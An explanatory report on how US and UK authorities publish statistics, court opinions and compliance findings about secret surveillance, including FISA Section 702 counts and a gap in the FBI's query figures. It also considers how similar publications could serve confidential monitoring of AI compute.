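# Public statistics and declassified opinions as a check on secret monitoring, from surveillance to compute

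## What do transparency reports and released court opinions tell the public?

Governments that monitor people in secret sometimes publish part of the record afterwards. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, publishes yearly counts of court orders, surveillance targets and searches. US law also requires the government to review important decisions of its secret surveillance court for release. In the United Kingdom, an independent commissioner from the senior judiciary inspects the bodies that hold covert powers and reports the findings each year. These publications usually do not name the people under surveillance. They are meant to let outsiders judge how much secret monitoring goes on, its legal basis and whether officials follow the rules.

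If governments collect confidential information about who holds compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, they could release similar publications about that monitoring. They could draw on more than a decade of experience with publications about surveillance.

### The US law and its vocabulary

Most of the American terms come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Under its original procedure, the government asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) for permission to watch a particular person or group. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Chief Justice designates the court's eleven federal judges, who usually hear only the government's side. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) defines a target as a person, group or foreign power that uses a phone number,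 email address or similar identifier from which the government seeks to collect information.

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removed the need for an individual court order. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a certification listing the categories of intelligence they wanted, such as information on international terrorism. They also submitted the agencies' procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. If the court approved the certification and procedures, the agencies chose the targets themselves and could compel phone and internet companies to help. Every target had to be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believed to be abroad.

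When Americans write to such a target, the government collects those messages too. A query is a search of data that the government already holds, using a term such as a name or an email address. An analyst can use one to look up an American in messages that the government collected without a warrant, and critics of Section 702 want Congress to require a warrant for such queries.

The FBI issues national security letters under other statutes. It uses each letter to demand specified records from a company, such as a subscriber's details or bank records, for a national security investigation, without a judge's prior approval. One letter can contain several requests. If it lists three email addresses, ODNI counts one letter and three requests.

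Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and that the court had approved a certification in March. That allows collection until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The privacy site anoni.net reported in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) that Congress was still considering in early December whether to restore the law.

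The public knows of the March approval only because lawmakers and their aides talked about it. The two leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days, in a letter that another senator read into the record on April 30. The Congressional Research Service noted that no published order had appeared by June 22, so for about three months outsiders could not read the ruling on which the whole programme depended.

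### Why secrecy weakens ordinary accountability

People can normally notice when officials treat them unlawfully, and then complain and sue. Under secret surveillance, they don't know they are being watched, so they can't do either.

The clearest demonstration is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued on the day Section 702 became law. They argued that their foreign contacts were likely targets and that the agencies would therefore sweep up their own calls and emails. Five of the nine justices threw the case out for lack of standing, the right to bring a claim at all, because the plaintiffs could not show that an injury was "certainly impending". The majority listed five things the plaintiffs had to guess:

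- that the government would target their contacts
- that it would use Section 702 and not some other power
- that the FISC would approve
- that the interception would succeed
- that their own messages would be among those collected

The plaintiffs could do little more than guess, because the government kept the facts they needed secret. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought common sense was enough to show that the interception was as likely as most future events that courts accept as grounds for a suit.

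The majority denied that its ruling put the law beyond review. It pointed out that the FISC examines the agencies' procedures, that the government must notify a defendant before using intercepted material in a prosecution, and that a company can challenge an order to assist. ODNI counted only twelve criminal proceedings with FISA notices from 2023 to 2025, and none involved Section 702 information. The low count is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, because most targets live abroad and will never face an American court. Still, it means that notices to defendants lead to very little review. A company has obtained review at least once, in 2008, when a provider challenged orders under a predecessor law. The appeals court above the FISC agreed that the provider could sue, then ruled against it.

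After Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed American and British surveillance programmes in 2013, several civil liberties groups took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights, according to the American Society of International Law. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2021), the judges reasoned that people who do not know about the surveillance cannot seek a remedy, so the procedures themselves must provide equivalent protection. They asked for independent approval at the start, supervision throughout and independent review afterwards. They also wanted a remedy for anyone who suspects interception, and accepted that it can work without notifying the people concerned.

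The judgment requires the law to be clear enough for citizens to know the circumstances in which the authorities may use secret powers. The law need not let people predict when the authorities will use them, since people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. On that view, a government must make its rules public but may keep its operations secret.

### From the Snowden disclosures to statute

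The Supreme Court decided *Clapper* in February 2013, a few months before Snowden's disclosures showed, among other things, that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Surveillance and the Future of Standing to Sue Post-Clapper* (2013) warned that even after the disclosures, new plaintiffs might struggle to establish standing, as those in *Clapper* had, because legal privileges shield government information they would need as evidence.

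Pressure for publication had more effect. In June 2013 President Obama told the intelligence agencies to declassify as much as they could about certain surveillance programmes. ODNI published the first of its annual reports, the *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* (2014), on June 26, 2014. The Benton Institute's *US Intelligence Community Offers a Little Insight Into Surveillance Activities* gives the main figures for 2013 as about 1,900 FISA orders, 178 further requests for business records and some 19,000 national security letters.

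The Benton Institute's summary of ODNI's first report criticised its vague definitions and the lack of earlier years for comparison. *Clear as Mud* (2014), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, objected that the government's way of counting orders and targets made its figures hard to interpret and even harder to compare with those published by technology companies. The Next Web (2014) quoted an example in which the government demands data from many companies about all the accounts of an organisation's many members, but may still count only one target. ODNI has now issued thirteen reports, so readers can compare years. The objection about targets still applies because the 2026 definition, like the first, lets a whole group count as one.

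The first report was voluntary, and a later director could have ended the reporting. Congress then made many of the statistics a legal requirement in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2, 2015, as ODNI acknowledged. *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions* (Mackey, 2019) describes the Act as a response to the Snowden disclosures and an attempt to stop the FISC from keeping its decisions secret. The Act required the government to release the court's significant opinions, a provision that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had campaigned for.

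In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 changed how officials obtain permission to use covert powers and created the post of Investigatory Powers Commissioner, according to *What happened before the Investigatory Powers Act?*, published by the commissioner's office (IPCO). The UK government's *Oversight factsheet* on the bill promised a commissioner with "a clear mandate to inform Parliament and the public". IPCO opened on September 1, 2017 and took over the work of three older oversight bodies, according to its annual report for that year. IPCO reports in *Investigatory Powers* that over 600 public authorities can use at least some covert powers. Up to 15 Judicial Commissioners support the commissioner. They are serving or former senior judges who must approve many warrants before they take effect. The commissioner reports to the Prime Minister every year. IPCO is an arm's-length body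 of the Home Office, the interior ministry, but stresses that its oversight is independent.

### Counts, legal interpretations and findings

These reforms put different sorts of information before the public, and one sort cannot stand in for another.

Counts in transparency reports show how often the government used a power and whether that use is rising or falling, but not whether any particular use was lawful or worthwhile. An outsider who sees the number of targets rise cannot tell whether the threat grew or the government loosened its standard for choosing targets. ODNI attributes yearly changes to shifting priorities, world events, new technology and changes in how targets behave, and says it often cannot disclose the reasons without revealing sensitive information.

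Released opinions show what the government believes the law permits and what the court allows. According to ODNI's count, the FISC issued three Section 702 orders in 2025, one of them a refusal. The opinions give the reason for the refusal. The government had asked for a new certification covering the drug trade. Under FISA, information about Americans must be *necessary* to a purpose such as national defence, while information about foreigners need only *relate* to it. The judge found the application broadly sound but wanted the NSA and the CIA to write the stricter standard for Americans into their rules for handling and searching the data. The agencies amended the rules, and the court approved the certification in April. The count alone would not have revealed that a judge had corrected the agencies' rules on a point that affects Americans. The opinions do not show how many people the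 agencies later targeted under the new certification, or whether analysts followed the amended rules.

Findings about errors and breaches help the public judge whether staff followed the rules. In Britain these come from the commissioner's inspections. In the United States, the Justice Department and ODNI write joint assessments of compliance with Section 702, and the government releases versions of them. The FISC also reviews reports of breaches before it renews a certification, so its opinions sometimes contain findings about compliance as well as legal rulings. ODNI is careful to say that agencies report every *identified* incident to the court and to Congress, because breaches that nobody detects can't be reported. A low number of errors may therefore mean careful staff or a poor search for mistakes, and readers need to know how inspectors searched before they can be reassured by it.

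### Compute and the companies that hold it

Engineers measure compute in chips or in the number of arithmetic operations a task requires. Training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips running together in data centres for weeks or months. Chips are among the few ingredients of advanced AI that a government can count from outside, because they are physical goods that somebody has to make, sell, house and power, whereas ideas and software are easy to copy and hard to trace. A government might want to know who can train a potentially dangerous model, whether a developer has declared all its large training runs, or whether export-controlled chips have reached a forbidden buyer. Compute monitoring means collecting this information through company reports, inspections and record requests, which are official demands for specified records, similar to national security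 letters.

Companies would have good reason to want their answers kept confidential. A rival could use a full report to work out how many chips a developer owns and when it is preparing a new model. A thief or a foreign intelligence service could learn which building to attack. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, would have to reveal its customers. Officials who want candid reports will probably have to promise secrecy, and the public then won't be able to see what officials do with the information.

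Compute monitoring differs from surveillance mainly in who is watched. ODNI estimated that Section 702 had about 350,000 targets in 2025, whereas compute monitoring would fall mostly on a few large chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers. A company that receives a record request knows about it, employs lawyers and can object, much as the provider did in 2008. Its customers may not know about the request, which would put them in roughly the same position as the *Clapper* plaintiffs. Companies are also unlikely to complain if a regulator asks too little of them, a problem that seldom arises in surveillance law, so the public needs a way to spot inactivity as well as abuse.

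Publishing small numbers can also help reveal who the target is. In 2024 the FISC issued one order for a pen register, a device that records which numbers a phone contacts but not what anyone says. ODNI could publish that the order had one target because that target might be almost anyone. If a government announced that it had opened one enforcement case against a developer of the largest AI models, readers could narrow the developer down to a handful of companies.

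Any publication about compute monitoring must therefore neither help evaders nor expose commercial secrets. Surveillance agencies have long dealt with the first risk. In a footnote to *Clapper*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that the government might privately tell a judge whether it was watching the plaintiffs, because a terrorist could then file a suit and learn from the judge's decision whether he was under surveillance. Commercial secrets need separate protection because the two risks can come from different information. The number of chips that one company reported would tell an evader little about detection methods but could be valuable to a rival. Publishing a list of the warning signs that prompt a record request would help anyone trying to hide a data centre, even though it would reveal nothing about any company's business.

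## How does the US government count its secret surveillance?

ODNI (2026) released its figures for 2025 on April 1, 2026, after the Director of National Intelligence had declassified them. Section 1873 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires most of them. Each April the director must publish the number of orders the FISC issued under each part of FISA in the previous year, with a "good faith estimate" of the number of targets. The director must also publish the number of national security letters and, for some powers, estimate how many phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers the government collected. Congress did not require a count of how many Americans' messages the agencies pick up under Section 702 while watching foreigners, and ODNI does not give one.

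The totals use several different units, so a power can seem rarely or widely used depending on the unit. These are ODNI's main figures for the past three years. "Probable-cause orders" are orders for surveillance or physical searches that a judge approves target by target.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable-cause orders | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Targets of those orders | 759 | 602 | 606 |
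| Section 702 orders | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Business records orders | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Targets of those orders | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Identifiers collected under those orders | 5,421 | 63,260 | 268,369 |
| National security letters | 11,158 | 10,854 | 8,865 |
| Requests inside those letters | 32,946 | 37,267 | 29,203 |
| American identities the NSA revealed on request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

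### Orders and targets

ODNI counts an order each time the FISC grants or denies an application. A renewal counts as a new order, because the government must apply again and the court must again find that the application meets the law's requirements. An amendment does not count, even if it adds newly discovered email accounts to the surveillance. Some orders against Americans abroad last at most 90 days, so watching one person for a year under them adds four or five orders to the total.

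ODNI counts each target of a probable-cause order once, however many orders name that person. If one order covers four people, ODNI counts one order and four targets. The two totals can therefore move in opposite directions. In 2025, orders fell by 19% while the number of targets rose by four. An earlier ODNI report gives 1,767 orders and 1,144 targets for 2013. Orders have since fallen by 84% but targets by only 47%, so the order count alone greatly overstates the decline in surveillance.

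Counting Section 702 targets requires a different rule, because analysts often start with an address and do not know who else uses it or what other addresses its owner has. ODNI counts each phone number or email address as a separate target until an agency learns that the same person uses another one. A foreigner with two phones and an email account may count as three targets until an analyst connects them, and then as one. ODNI chose this rule to reduce the risk of understating how many people the agencies target. The rule tends to raise the total, but counting a whole group as one target lowers it, so the number of people could be higher or lower than 349,823. The total could also fall because analysts had become better at linking accounts, even if the same people were still under surveillance.

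The number of Section 702 orders is a very poor measure of the scale of surveillance, because the agencies choose the targets themselves. The count rose from one in 2023 to three in 2025 only because the court issued two orders on the drug certification, first refusing it and later approving an amended version. The third order, in March, renewed the existing certifications on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments.

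ODNI describes the 2025 rise in Section 702 targets as in line with earlier increases, but the total grew by 20%, compared with 9% the year before. The drug certification may account for some of the difference, but outsiders cannot tell because ODNI does not break down the targets by certification.

### The courts' own count

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles statistics for the federal judiciary, publishes a yearly report on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). Its totals differ from those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). For Section 702, the Administrative Office counts certifications, while ODNI counts orders. The March 2025 order covered three certifications, so it counts as three under the Administrative Office's method and one under ODNI's.

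The larger difference is that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts includes what happens to proposed applications, whereas the Justice Department and ODNI count only final ones. The government must send the FISC a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider the matter. If the court signals that it will refuse, the government can rewrite the application or drop it.

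The Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts for 2025 in the same letter to Congress. By the department's method, the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. Of these, 250 sought electronic surveillance, and the FISC approved all 250 and changed the proposed orders in eight. By the courts' method, the government submitted 257 proposed applications, of which the FISC granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The department's count makes the court look much more compliant than the courts' count, in which it modified or denied, at least in part, 39% of proposed applications. Some of the 82 modifications may have been minor, because the Administrative Office counts a new reporting requirement as a modification.

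The difference between the two methods can also leave a refusal out of a year's count. ODNI reports that in January 2025 the court rejected an FBI application involving a classified surveillance technique, because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or accounts it wanted to watch. The Department of Justice's final applications for 2025 include no such refusal. The most likely reason is that the FBI applied in 2024, since the courts decided one application left over from that year.

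### Letters and searches

In 2024 the FBI issued 3% fewer national security letters than in 2023 but made 13% more requests in them. As ODNI warns, neither figure is a count of people, because the FBI may send several letters about one person's phones, email accounts and bank.

The Department of Justice comes closer. It divides the 29,203 requests of 2025 as follows:

- 7,519 requests about 1,962 Americans
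- 14,004 requests about 3,819 foreigners
- 7,680 requests for subscriber details only, about 1,690 people whom the department does not divide by nationality

Together, these counts cover at most 7,471 people, about a quarter of the number of requests. The true number is probably lower, because the FBI counts a person twice if two letters spell the name differently or were issued under different statutes.

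ODNI uses two rules to count the searches that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center make of Section 702 data using terms tied to Americans. When these agencies search the contents of messages, ODNI counts each different term once, even if analysts use it 15 times. When they search only metadata, such as who contacted whom, ODNI counts every search, so a phone number used 15 times counts 15 times. For 2025, ODNI reports 7,724 terms and 8,328 metadata searches. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully added together. Neither gives the number of Americans involved, since one person may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The agencies also count terms differently. The NSA counts the terms it has approved, including any that nobody went on to use, while the CIA counts the terms its staff used.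 The FBI's searches have their own counting rules and a more troubled history.

### Three orders and 268,369 identifiers

Under the business records part of FISA, the FISC can order a company to hand over records for an intelligence investigation. ODNI explains how it counts the results with an invented target, John Doe, who has email accounts with three companies. The government makes one request and the court grants it, directing all three companies to produce records. Each company returns ten other addresses that were in contact with Doe's. If none of them overlap, the government has collected

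3 targeted addresses + (3 companies × 10 other addresses) = 33 identifiers.

ODNI would record one order, one target and 33 identifiers. Thirty of the 33 belong to Doe's contacts, whom the government was not targeting.

In 2025 the court issued three business records orders with three targets, down from eight orders and five targets in 2024. The number of identifiers more than quadrupled, from 63,260 to 268,369, and the average per order rose from about 7,900 to about 89,500. A report limited to orders and targets would miss this increase and make the power appear to be falling out of use. In 2016, according to an earlier ODNI report, 84 orders produced 125,354 identifiers, less than half as many as the three orders of 2025.

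ODNI explains only in general terms that targets use varying numbers of accounts, which affects how many contacts appear in the records. The Department of Justice reports that in two of the three applications, the term defining which records the government wanted did not identify an individual, an account or a personal device. The law also allows other specific terms, such as an address. A request for records connected with an address could bring in many more people than a request about one person's email. Neither agency says which order produced most of the identifiers, so it is only a guess that a broader term was responsible, and ODNI's table alone would not suggest it.

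The identifier total overstates the number of people when one person has several addresses. But ODNI also leaves out identifiers that appear on items such as a paper receipt or in a shop's surveillance video, which lowers the total. The number of orders is small partly because the broad version of the power expired in March 2020 for new investigations. Every later order that ODNI has identified relied on an exception for older investigations or offences.

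### Swings and gaps in the NSA's figures

When the NSA sends other agencies an intelligence report that mentions an American, it usually replaces the name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person". A recipient who needs to know the identity can ask the NSA to reveal it, which officials call unmasking. The number of identities the NSA unmasked rose by 90% in 2025, from 12,873 to 24,487.

ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure in the United States. It gives the same explanation for the peak of 31,330 in 2023. In its report for 2024, ODNI added that the identities in the 2023 case did not belong to individuals. The legal term "U.S. person" includes companies, so a long list of potential hacking victims can make up most of a year's total, even if officials are no more interested in private citizens than before. For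 2025, ODNI does not state whether the identities belonged to people or organisations.

The unmasking figure also leaves out Americans whom the NSA names from the start. Reports naming Americans this way rose from 1,531 in 2024 to 2,000 in 2025, while reports with masked identities fell from 2,807 to 2,423. ODNI shows this steadier trend in a later table, but its summary of the year's main changes includes only the unmaskings, which one unusual report had distorted.

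ODNI publishes a second unmasking table, which covers requests to all 18 US intelligence agencies and information from any source. It lists 14,174 requests for 2025, up from 12,613. According to a note below the table, one unnamed agency's numbers are missing and ODNI will add them next year. The true total is therefore at least 14,174, and outsiders can't tell how much higher it might be. Because a single request can cover many identities, the NSA alone could reveal more identities than the total number of requests made to all the agencies.

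ODNI's counting method has changed during the series, although ODNI also assures readers that it does not change. Its reports for 2015 and 2016 counted an unmasking only when the NSA revealed an individual's name or title. According to ODNI's report for 2018, the NSA later began to publish the total for all identities, including email addresses, phone numbers and companies. Joining the old figures to the new ones would show a rise that came partly from the broader definition.

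The published counts also contain plain mistakes. ODNI gave the number of business records identifiers for 2023 as 5,412 in one report and 5,421 in the next, evidently because somebody swapped two digits. The FBI made a more serious mistake in the 2016 figures by switching the identifier totals for business records and pen registers. ODNI corrected the error a year later.

### Small numbers in print

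None of this uncertainty comes from rounding. Section 1873 does not require ODNI to blur small numbers of orders or targets. ODNI reports that in 2025, as in 2024, the court issued one pen register order with one target, a foreigner. The 2025 order yielded 19,484 identifiers. But the U.S. Code requires ODNI to report any estimate below 500 identifiers as "fewer than 500". If John Doe's were the only business records order of the year, ODNI would publish that phrase instead of the number 33.

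The Department of Justice reports the number of targets only as a range. In 2025, the government targeted between 500 and 999 people for electronic surveillance, of whom between zero and 499 were Americans. Four weeks before the department released these figures, ODNI had published specific estimates of 606 targets, 49 of them American, for a slightly wider group that includes physical searches. Anyone who reads both can narrow the department's ranges to roughly 500 to 606 targets and no more than 49 Americans, so the ranges protect very little.

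The government will publish a national total for the year even if it is only one, but it keeps monthly statistics for individual FISA powers secret. One new power was in use for only one month of 2015, so ODNI gave its figures to Congress in a classified annex.

The government has also withheld small numbers because of what they might imply. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts blacked out how many Section 702 certifications the government had submitted and how many were still awaiting a decision, after the Justice Department advised that both figures were classified. The concern was probably that a pending certification could have hinted at a new use of Section 702, since the court did not rule on the drug certification until February 2025. The *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* records that the office restored the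 figures in June 2025, once the executive branch no longer considered them secret.

### Half a billion call records from 40 targets

The published counts that caused the most alarm were for a phone records programme that has since ended. It was set up under the USA FREEDOM Act and replaced the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in November 2015 with a narrower system, in which the phone companies kept the records. If the NSA suspected that a terrorist was using a certain number, it asked the FISC to approve that number. The companies then handed over records of the number's calls, and then records for every number it had been in contact with. The records gave the phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not its content, the customer's name or the phone's location.

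ODNI illustrated the counting with seven phones. The target's phone is in contact with two others, and each of those with two more, which makes six connected pairs. Suppose that each pair makes 500 calls and that the companies produce a record for both sides of every call. The result is

6 pairs × 500 calls × 2 records = 6,000 records

from one order, one target and seven phone numbers.

The totals for the programme's three full years of published figures were as follows.

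| | Orders | Targets | Call records | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534,396,285 | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434,238,543 | 39.5 million |

The first two rows come from ODNI's report for 2017. The third comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of ODNI's report for 2018. The government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) cites the same total, rounded.

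Congress had asked for the number of unique identifiers. ODNI said the government lacked the technical means to separate them out, so it published the number of records, including duplicates and foreign phone numbers. That choice made the programme look as large as possible. ODNI's hypothetical example has about 857 records for each phone number. At that ratio, the 2017 total would correspond to some 620,000 phone numbers. The real ratio is unknown, but even a much smaller number of phone numbers would be striking for 40 targets.

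Just Security's *Intel Community's Annual Transparency Report Raises Questions* quickly pointed out that the number of records had more than tripled while orders stayed level and targets fell, and suggested that the reform was not working as well as Congress had intended. SC Magazine's *NSA collected 530 million calls and texts in 2017* repeated an ODNI spokesman's explanation that the method of counting had not changed, but that the number of approved search terms and the amount of data phone companies keep vary from year to year. The published figures show neither factor, so readers could not test the explanation.

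In August 2019 the NSA stopped using its power to acquire call records and deleted the ones it had acquired, according to ODNI, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. It is hard to show that publication caused this. Techdirt's *Latest ODNI Transparency Report Shows Steep Spike In Unmasking Requests* links the NSA's loss of interest to technical difficulties, which worsened once the phone companies held the data. PCLOB questioned how useful the records still were as terrorist groups moved from ordinary phone calls to more secure communications.

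ODNI's totals gave critics and the oversight board the same numbers to argue from while Congress decided whether to let the power expire. But the totals were a poor guide to the technical problems, because ODNI left out any record that failed the NSA's validation checks. It did not publish how many had failed, which might have been a more useful warning. Techdirt reported that Senator Ron Wyden said even the 2018 total was incomplete.

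## Did the FBI's published count of searches leave some out?

The FBI's count of its searches for Americans in Section 702 data was incomplete for 2024 and 2025, and nobody knows how many searches are missing. For part of each year, FBI staff had a tool that could search for an American's messages without recording it as a search. The published total fell by 90% in 2024, and opponents of a warrant requirement cited the fall as evidence that Congress had already fixed the problem.

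### From exemption to legal duty

Congress began requiring query statistics in 2015 but exempted the FBI, even though the bureau's domestic work leads it to search for Americans more often than other agencies do. ODNI began publishing FBI figures voluntarily in its report for 2021. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 20, 2024 ended the exemption.

By then the FBI had a long record of improper searches. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, found that they rose sharply from about 2016. Many of the staff responsible had misunderstood the legal standard, under which a search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. In 2018 the FISC ruled that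 the FBI's practice violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, lists baseless searches for information about protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026).

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives the first published figure as up to 3.4 million searches in 2021, followed by around 200,000 in 2022. The FBI had been counting repeated searches, but it then began counting each different term only once a year, as the CIA does. These are the totals by the newer method, for years that run from December to November.

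| Year ending in November | Terms counted as American | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

Mixing the two methods exaggerates the decline. With duplicates removed from both years, the count fell 52% from 2022 to 2023, but comparing about 200,000 for 2022 with 57,094 for 2023 gives a fall of 71%. Just Security also describes the newer figure as roughly the number of Americans searched for, which ODNI's rule doesn't support because one American can still account for several terms.

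### What moved the number

DOJ OIG reports that the vast majority of the 2021 increase in searches came from "batch jobs" in a single case, about foreign hackers' attempts to break into US infrastructure. In a batch job, the FBI can run many searches together if they share a justification.

When the FBI runs searches in a batch, it counts all of them as searches for Americans if even one term is tied to an American. In ODNI's example, a batch of 50 terms adds 50 to the total even though 49 of them relate to foreigners. The rule ensures that safeguards such as the written justification apply to the whole batch. That is sensible for protecting privacy, but it can inflate the count for a batch of that size by a factor of up to fifty. ODNI doesn't publish how many of the terms were foreign, so readers can't correct for this. It did report that 3,486 searches were run through the batch tool in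 2025. If the year's total of 7,413 includes all of those, batch jobs make up almost half of it.

The largest fall in the count followed a change to a default setting. Agents often search several databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 the FBI's system included Section 702 data unless they opted out. Many searched it by accident, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The FBI changed the default so that agents had to opt in, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs. The next year's total was 96% lower. Because some of the earlier searches of this data were accidental, the fall is weak evidence of how many Americans the FBI was interested in.

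Batch jobs then became rare. A table in the FISC's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists 153 batch jobs between March and November 2022, 62 in the following twelve months and 13 in the twelve months after that. They had almost stopped by autumn 2023, several months before RISAA. Some of the fall from 57,094 to 5,518 therefore probably had little to do with the Act. The table does not give the number of terms in each batch, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fall that was.

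RISAA then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, and FBI leaders initially allowed only lawyers to do it. The Act also banned most searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, but an exception lets the FBI look for material that prosecutors must disclose in court cases. ODNI counted 1,081 of these disclosure searches in 2025, up from 113 the year before. The increase of 968 equals about half of the rise in the overall total, but the true share is probably smaller because ODNI left duplicates in the disclosure figures.

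RISAA also produced some evidence about whom the FBI was looking for. In 2025, 3,934 of the search terms related to Americans who were targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, and agents used 786 primarily to protect the American in question. The searches covered only messages the FBI itself receives, which come from about 3% of Section 702 targets.

### How the filter escaped the count

The FBI stores and searches Section 702 data mainly in a database that DOJ OIG calls System 1. System 1 included an "advanced filter function" that let an agent choose a case file, or a target's phone number or email address, and open a drop-down list of "participants" who had been in contact with the target. The list also showed how often each participant appeared. The agent could then select a participant and read that person's communications.

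Suppose an agent looks up a foreign suspect and the list of contacts includes Jane Roe, an American. If the agent types her email address into the search box, the system prompts the agent for a written reason, a lawyer has to approve the search, and the FBI adds one term to its annual count. If the agent instead picks her name from the list, her messages appear without any of those steps.

The intelligence agencies define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Section 702 information from their systems. Sorting the results of an earlier query, searching within them, and some kinds of filtering do not count as new queries. The FBI treated the participants filter as this kind of follow-up step, but lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division eventually concluded that each time a user selected a participant, the filter ran a new search of the raw data with that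 participant's account as the search term.

The tool's searches had therefore always met the legal definition of a query. The FBI left them out of the count because it had classified them wrongly and had not set up System 1 to log them.

The division's lawyers audit the FBI's searches but have no access to System 1. They see how it works by watching FBI staff use it during office reviews and training. They became aware of the filter in about August 2024 and told the FISC, which ordered further reports. It took them until February 2025 to report their conclusion that the filter ran queries. The FBI switched the filter off early that year, rebuilt it to log searches and prompt users for the required information, and turned it back on after the division approved the new version.

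The rebuilt tool could not recover the missing data. The division told the court that it lacked the past data needed to check whether the searches had been lawful, and it was still working with the FBI to find out what records might exist. Just Security points out that it is unclear how long the filter had been in use before August 2024, so earlier totals may be incomplete too.

The lawyers thought that most of the filter searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each was narrower than the search before it. That argument is reasonable, but a search can return fewer messages and still intrude more on an American. As the FISC explained, a search for an American usually reflects an interest in that person, whom the government was not allowed to target under Section 702. A lawful reason for looking up the foreign suspect does not automatically justify reading Jane Roe's messages.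 The lawyers also concluded that filter searches for Americans had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping.

The gap also affects the FBI's compliance rate. ODNI's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports a rate of 98.9%, but that rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as involving Americans and that the Justice Department had reviewed. Nobody had identified the filter searches, so the rate excludes them. If the department had reviewed 5,000 searches at that rate, and agents had run another 500 through the filter without approval, the true rate would have been about 90%. The 500 is invented because no real figure exists, but the example shows how few unrecorded searches it would take to lower the rate substantially.

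Even when the FBI logs a search, the count depends on staff labelling it correctly. For one quarter in late 2024, the government reported 2,275 searches for Americans to the FISC. It also found 56 searches that staff had wrongly labelled as not involving an American, and 261 wrongly labelled as involving one, of which 113 were deliberate entries during system tests. On these figures, labelling errors inflated the count more than they reduced it. However, the Justice Department checks every search labelled American and only samples the rest, so its reviewers are more likely to notice a search that the FBI wrongly included than one it wrongly left out.

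### Why did the number fall?

ODNI attributes the low totals since RISAA largely to technical and policy controls and to individual caution. The controls clearly mattered in 2022, when the total fell sharply after the default setting changed. Compliance also improved. FBI auditors found that 82% of sampled searches from the year to March 2021 met the legal standard, compared with 96% of a smaller sample from July 2021 to March 2022.

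The evidence for 2024 is weaker because batch jobs had already dwindled and, according to DOJ OIG, neither it, the FBI, nor the National Security Division has analysed the causes of the decline. "Caution" is also ambiguous, since it could describe an agent who drops an unjustified search or one who is afraid to run a useful search.

In April 2024 the FISC treated the drop in searches as in itself a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy than two or three years earlier. The FBI probably was intruding less, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of the improvement, because much of the 2021 peak came from one hacking case and the batch rule may have counted many foreigners' search terms as Americans'.

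The Brennan Center argues that the decline reported for 2024 rests on incomplete data and that the true total is probably unknowable. The court's opinion and the inspector general's review both support its claim that searches are missing from the count, but they do not show that the decline was not real. The true number of terms could have stayed level between 2023 and 2024 only if agents had used the filter on more than 51,000 additional American accounts that they had not looked up in any other way that year. No published evidence suggests that they used it on that scale.

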